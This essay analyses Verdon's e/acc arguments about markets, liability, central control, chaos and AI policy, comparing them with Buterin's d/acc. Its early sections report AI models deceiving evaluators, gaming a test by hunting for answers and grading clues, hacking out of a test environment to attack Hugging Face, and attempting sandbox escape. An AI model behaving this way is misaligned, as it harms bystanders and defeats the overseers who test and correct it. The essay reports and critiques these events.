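But free speech helps only once somebody knows about the problem, and a deceptive AI would make sure that fewer people did. Harris analyses a case in which a program earns computing power partly through real capability and partly by fooling its evaluators. If the two contributions add together and evolve independently, then under the conditions described earlier selection pushes both to their maximum, so buyers would get AI that is both more capable and more deceptive. The comparison with dogs is weak here because a wolf could not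 work out what its breeder was testing for and change its behaviour afterwards. Breeding can also produce animals that suit their owners but are bad for the neighbours, as it did with fighting dogs.

Harris suggests rewarding AI systems for their results on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement. That would remove one opportunity for deception, but events in 2026 showed that models can cheat on such tasks too.

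### Harm to people who were not customers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the systems around the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. According to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026), the models had been trying to pass the test by finding answers online and looking for clues about the grading. Quartz (2026) reported that the models got into four accounts on four outside services. Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited.

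More incidents came out in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, listed the breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were by then investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by AI models. But the companies carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, some of which deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases had caused no known harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way.

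Even so, the Hugging Face attack is a problem for the argument that customers will select for safe AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, so customers could not have refused to buy it. The victim was also a bystander, which makes the attack a small version of the shared gamble, in which one company took the risk and others bore part of the loss.

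Liability is the better tool here, because it can protect people who never bought anything. But Verdon describes it as applying to whoever "deploys" an AI system, and OpenAI was only testing one. He could reasonably extend the rule to cover tests, but the law is less settled than he needs it to be. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke in, which is hard to apply when a model did it unprompted. A civil claim for negligence would not need proof of intent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, but that was a request and not a court award. Liability is also limited as a deterrent, because a company can pay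 only what it has and so faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether an accident costs ten times what it is worth or ten thousand times.

Mills reports that OpenAI, without waiting for a new law, paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This is some evidence that publicity can restrain a company. MacCarthy and Beier are less hopeful about restraint in general. They compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone may lose permanently to one that doesn't, so they all keep going. Several leading AI executives seem to share this worry, since they responded to the incidents by asking for stronger regulation.

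Verdon's prediction that auditors would emerge because buyers demand proof has held up better. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Both companies did this voluntarily.

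METR and Redwood came in to assess OpenAI after an attack on another company, not because buyers had asked for a certificate, so the auditors did not arrive quite as Verdon described. Companies also still decide whether to grant access and on what terms. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can remove confidential material from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. A competitor that refuses all auditors breaks no agreement and faces consequences only if its customers or investors care.

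## Central control: chaos, missing information and single points of failure

Verdon and bayeslord argue in the 2022 tenets that governments are sure to do worse than markets. If so, the failures of markets would matter less. The argument depends little on thermodynamics, so Verdon and bayeslord could be right about central control even if physics does not favour growth.

### What a planner needs to know

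Verdon first complains that technocrats use "first or second-order" models, meaning roughly that they foresee the direct effect of a rule and perhaps one reaction to it. If a government limits the computing power a company may use to train an AI model, the direct effect is smaller models. But companies would then work harder to get more out of each calculation, and in a few years a model below the limit might do everything the government had worried about.

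Engineers often get by with cruder models than this. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without any information about the weather or open windows. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), wrote in 1956 that a controller in general needs enough different responses to match the disturbances that would push the system away from its target. How much a planner has to know therefore depends on the goal. Deciding what every firm in a country should make takes an impossible amount of knowledge, but removing lead from petrol took much less.

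Friedrich Hayek made a better argument against planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which Verdon and bayeslord do not cite. Hayek's premise is that knowledge is scattered, so his argument would hold even in an economy with no chaos. A shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty has useful knowledge that no statistics office will collect. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin uses less of it, without needing to know why it is scarce.

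Hayek gives a good reason to keep ministries from choosing AI products. But a price reflects a danger only if the buyer or seller has to pay for it, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government can restrict poisonous substances without undermining competition.

The tenets come closest to Hayek in holding that information decays on its way up a hierarchy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon gave the example of a company with 10,000 employees, and described managers who have five people under them and check on each once a week. In such a company, information from the bottom passes through six levels to reach the chief executive. If 90 per cent of what matters gets through each level, 53 per cent reaches the top, up to six weeks late.

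Hierarchies do lose detail like this, but they also reduce noise. If 100 branches each misjudge next month's sales by about 10 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, the average is off by only about 1 per cent. Urgent news can also skip levels, as when an airline reports a crash directly to national investigators.

Verdon and bayeslord add that central planning would fail even with total surveillance, because planners think in models simple enough for people to understand. An AI planner would not have that limit. Verdon answers on Manifold that any single model can take in only a limited amount of information, however clever it is. That is true, but it is mainly an argument against an AI that tries to run everything.

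### Chaos spoils forecasts more than corrections

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × exp(λt)

The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which Verdon cites when he explains why nobody can predict society in detail. If errors in a planner's picture of the economy double every year, λ is about 0.69, and an error of 1 per cent passes 100 per cent in under seven years. Measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 3.3 years.

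If the planner measures again every year, to within 1 per cent, and corrects course each time, the error grows to about 2 per cent before the next correction brings it back down. The seven-year forecast is still worthless, but the planner no longer needs it. If the planner corrects course only every three years, the error reaches 8 per cent.

Chaos can make control easier. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle, because the system responds strongly to small changes. Their method suits laboratory systems with a few variables, not societies, where people react to policy. Still, the tenets' claim that controlling a shifting chaotic process is "practically impossible" is too strong.

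Feedback works only if someone can see an error and undo it in time. That is possible with a rise in interest rates, which a central bank can reverse, but not with an engineered pandemic. Markets have the same limit as governments, because customers who abandon a bad product are also correcting an error after the fact. Chaos is therefore a reason to prefer reversible steps. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot be reversed, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. This is a problem for Verdon, who wants open models partly because the future is so hard to predict.

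### The analogy with quantum error correction

The last objection in the tenets is that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below. Verdon explains this with error correction, an idea from his old field. The simplest error-correcting code stores three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

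Quantum bits cannot be copied, so engineers spread the information in one bit across many. They regularly run checks that help locate errors without revealing the information, and a program called a decoder works out what to correct. A fault in one place does little damage because no one place holds the information. Verdon wants control of AI spread out too, because people "can get corrupted, they can get bought out", as he told Fridman.

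Verdon's example of a fragile system was OpenAI, whose board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks earlier. He thought a couple of board members had come close to destroying the company. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Altman was back within five days, so the board had less control than the example suggests.

Verdon accepts hierarchy. He says the best decoders are hierarchical, with each level handling errors locally, and that good companies work the same way: programmers fix their code within the day, managers check weekly, and executives look further ahead. He overstates the physics a little, because in principle the most accurate decoder uses all the checks at once. Local decoders give up some accuracy for speed, which is often a good trade, in companies as well.

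The analogy is weaker as an argument for free competition. Redundancy helps only when the parts are good enough. If each of three copies is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time. Verdon makes the same point about quantum computers, where adding poor components creates more errors than it removes. Engineers also plan a quantum code, deciding what every bit does and which states count as correct, while rival AI companies share no such plan. The analogy fits a regulator with several independent inspectors at least as well as it fits a market.

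Spreading things out can also create risks. Storing ten copies of a secret document in different places makes it less likely to be lost in a fire, but gives a thief more chances to steal it.

Verdon told Fridman that the optimal amount of central control "is always somewhere in the middle", and that systems work best at the edge between order and chaos. He said e/acc pushes towards chaos because order had too many supporters. The "edge of chaos" is an old hypothesis in complexity science with a mixed record. In 1993, Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield used simple simulated computers to try to reproduce a well-known result supporting it, and could not. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't show which side of the optimum AI policy is on today.

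Verdon later proposed a more practical rule, that those at the top should send down few bits of control because few bits of information reach them. But bits measure how detailed an order is, not how forceful it is. An order to close every airport takes one bit, and so does a ban on training models above a certain size. Verdon's rule therefore excludes micromanagement but not the pause he opposes.

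### Should anyone put a number on doom?

When Fridman asked Verdon for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI eventually kills all or most people, Verdon refused to give one. He said a proper estimate would cover every possible future, whereas people dwell on frightening ones because they evolved to. He also thinks the world is too chaotic for such an estimate. He compared it to Google's "quantum supremacy" experiment, where even the largest supercomputers could not work out the probabilities of certain outcomes.

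That experiment, published in 2019, used 53 quantum bits, which have about 9 quadrillion possible readings. Calculating the probability of one exact reading was hard, but broader questions were easy, since any single bit would come out as 1 about half the time. "AI kills most people" is a broad outcome that could happen in many ways. Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running many slightly different simulations, and if 30 in 100 produce rain, they can put the chance of rain at about 30 per cent. Nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophe against thousands of past cases, as forecasters can with rain, so Verdon is right to distrust precise figures. Even so, this justifies giving a wide range rather than refusing to estimate.

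Verdon also asks people who fear doom to trace the events that would lead to it and give each step a probability. He says they very often include a step that is highly unlikely or breaks the laws of physics. The exercise is useful, but it tests one path at a time, and he had just said that an estimate must cover every path. A chain of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the one before, has an 11 per cent chance of happening. If there are ten independent chains like this, the chance that at least one happens is 68 per cent.

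In practice, Verdon does compare probabilities. He told Fridman that tyranny through concentrated AI power has a "much higher likelihood" than science-fiction scenarios, because history shows what people do with too much power. Fridman had suggested estimating the probability of doom this way, by reasoning from human nature and from cases such as nuclear weapons.

If chaos rules out forecasts of doom, it should also rule out Verdon's forecast of growth. He answers that "the only prior we have is the laws of physics" (a prior is what someone believes before looking at the evidence), and that those laws favour growth. Some long-range forecasts are possible in chaotic systems. Nobody can predict the weather in London on a given day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. But meteorologists know why July is warmer, whereas dissipative adaptation does not determine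 whether a civilisation will grow. And if physical law were the only usable prior, Verdon could not appeal to the history of tyranny either.

### Verdon's AI policy

On Manifold, Verdon called a large gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger, because a country or company far enough ahead could predict its rivals well enough to control them. So he wants open models and rough parity between developers. He also wants "separation of AI and state". He argues that even if today's leaders are good people, a central AI project would attract those who want to seize it, and that if every major state had its own dominant AI, competition between them could lead to large wars.

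He opposes making people register their hardware. In 2023 he warned Fridman that President Biden's executive order on AI pointed in that direction. The order was much narrower. Its main reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken one of the best graphics processors of the time about 3,000 years. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Verdon's larger worry is that safety has no natural stopping point, because someone can always demand more certainty and more surveillance to get it. This is a real danger with emergency powers, but societies routinely accept less than maximum safety. For example, they set speed limits higher than the safest possible speed.

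Verdon and Steve Hsu agreed on Manifold that stopping AI would take something like a world government, because any country left out would race ahead. Verdon said such a government would have to control "every ounce of compute", and that China and the United States would both secretly break an agreement to pause. Cheating is a serious problem, but a handful of firms control the supply of advanced chips, as Verdon himself complains, and inspectors could watch those firms and the largest data centres without searching people's homes. This monitoring would become harder if he succeeds in creating more ways to build AI hardware.

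Fridman objected that acceleration can centralise power as easily as deceleration can. A company that makes a breakthrough may keep it secret and dominate the market, and some technologies, like the atomic bomb, need resources that no hobbyist has. Verdon replied that open models and new kinds of hardware are meant to prevent this. If so, speed alone is not enough to prevent centralisation, and it matters which technologies people accelerate.

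### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism* in autumn 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technology. Buterin agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology does great harm, but he treats AI as fundamentally different from other inventions. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. It aims to speed up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is provably free of certain flaws.

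Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated his worry that superintelligent AI built in the wrong way could bring doom or permanently disempower humans. Coinlive summarises two proposals from the essay. The first would make the users, deployers and developers of AI liable, which would cover OpenAI's tests where Verdon's rule for deployers might not. The second is a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial AI hardware, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Chips would need regular approval from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies would have to approve all the chips or none, so they could not favour a particular country or company. Verdon's objection about single points of failure still applies, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI.

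Verdon told Fridman that d/acc was a "fork" of e/acc that sought a middle ground with effective altruism and AI safety. He and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) lists open source, concentrated power and whether anyone can steer acceleration among the subjects. Both men fear concentrated power, but Buterin also worries about losing control of AI and would accept some delay to avoid it. Coinlive reports that he considers reaching AGI in eight years safer than in four, and that he thinks a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year one unacceptable. He also doubts that humanity can choose the slower path.

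A delay helps if people use it to find and fix mistakes, as with the yearly corrections in the example above. It helps less if one developer keeps working in secret, which Verdon expects to happen.

### Parity and takeoff since 2023

Verdon told Fridman in 2023 that nobody would dominate the market if open models stayed close behind the leaders. Open models have stayed fairly close. The best are now Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi models, and they trail the strongest released models by some months. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap is wider than public comparisons suggest.

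On Manifold, Verdon complained that Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI could not match. But rivals can catch up, as he hoped, and they have done so before. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead when it appeared in March 2023, but by early 2024 Google and Anthropic had models of about the same standard.

Verdon's doubts about a fast takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, look weaker. He told Fridman that he expected "one big exponential" and not a hyperbolic singularity. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years. Verdon is right that physical limits rule out infinite growth, but a few shortened doublings might be enough to make a takeoff dangerously fast.

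People who expect a fast takeoff say it would happen through AI that speeds up AI research, and Verdon accepts part of this. On Manifold he called AI a technology that can "improve itself further", though he thinks the physical limits of computation rule out an overnight jump. He also told Fridman that learning about the physical world takes costly experiments, which would hold AI back. The need for experiments may well slow AI in chemistry and nanotechnology, but it is less of an obstacle to writing software.

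Faster progress makes parity harder to keep. If the pace doubles, a developer six months behind has as much progress to make up as one a year behind had before. Faster progress also leaves less time to correct errors. If errors in the earlier example doubled every six months, a 1 per cent error would grow to 4 per cent between yearly checks, and keeping it to 2 per cent would require a check every six months. The auditors and customers Verdon relies on would have to work faster too.
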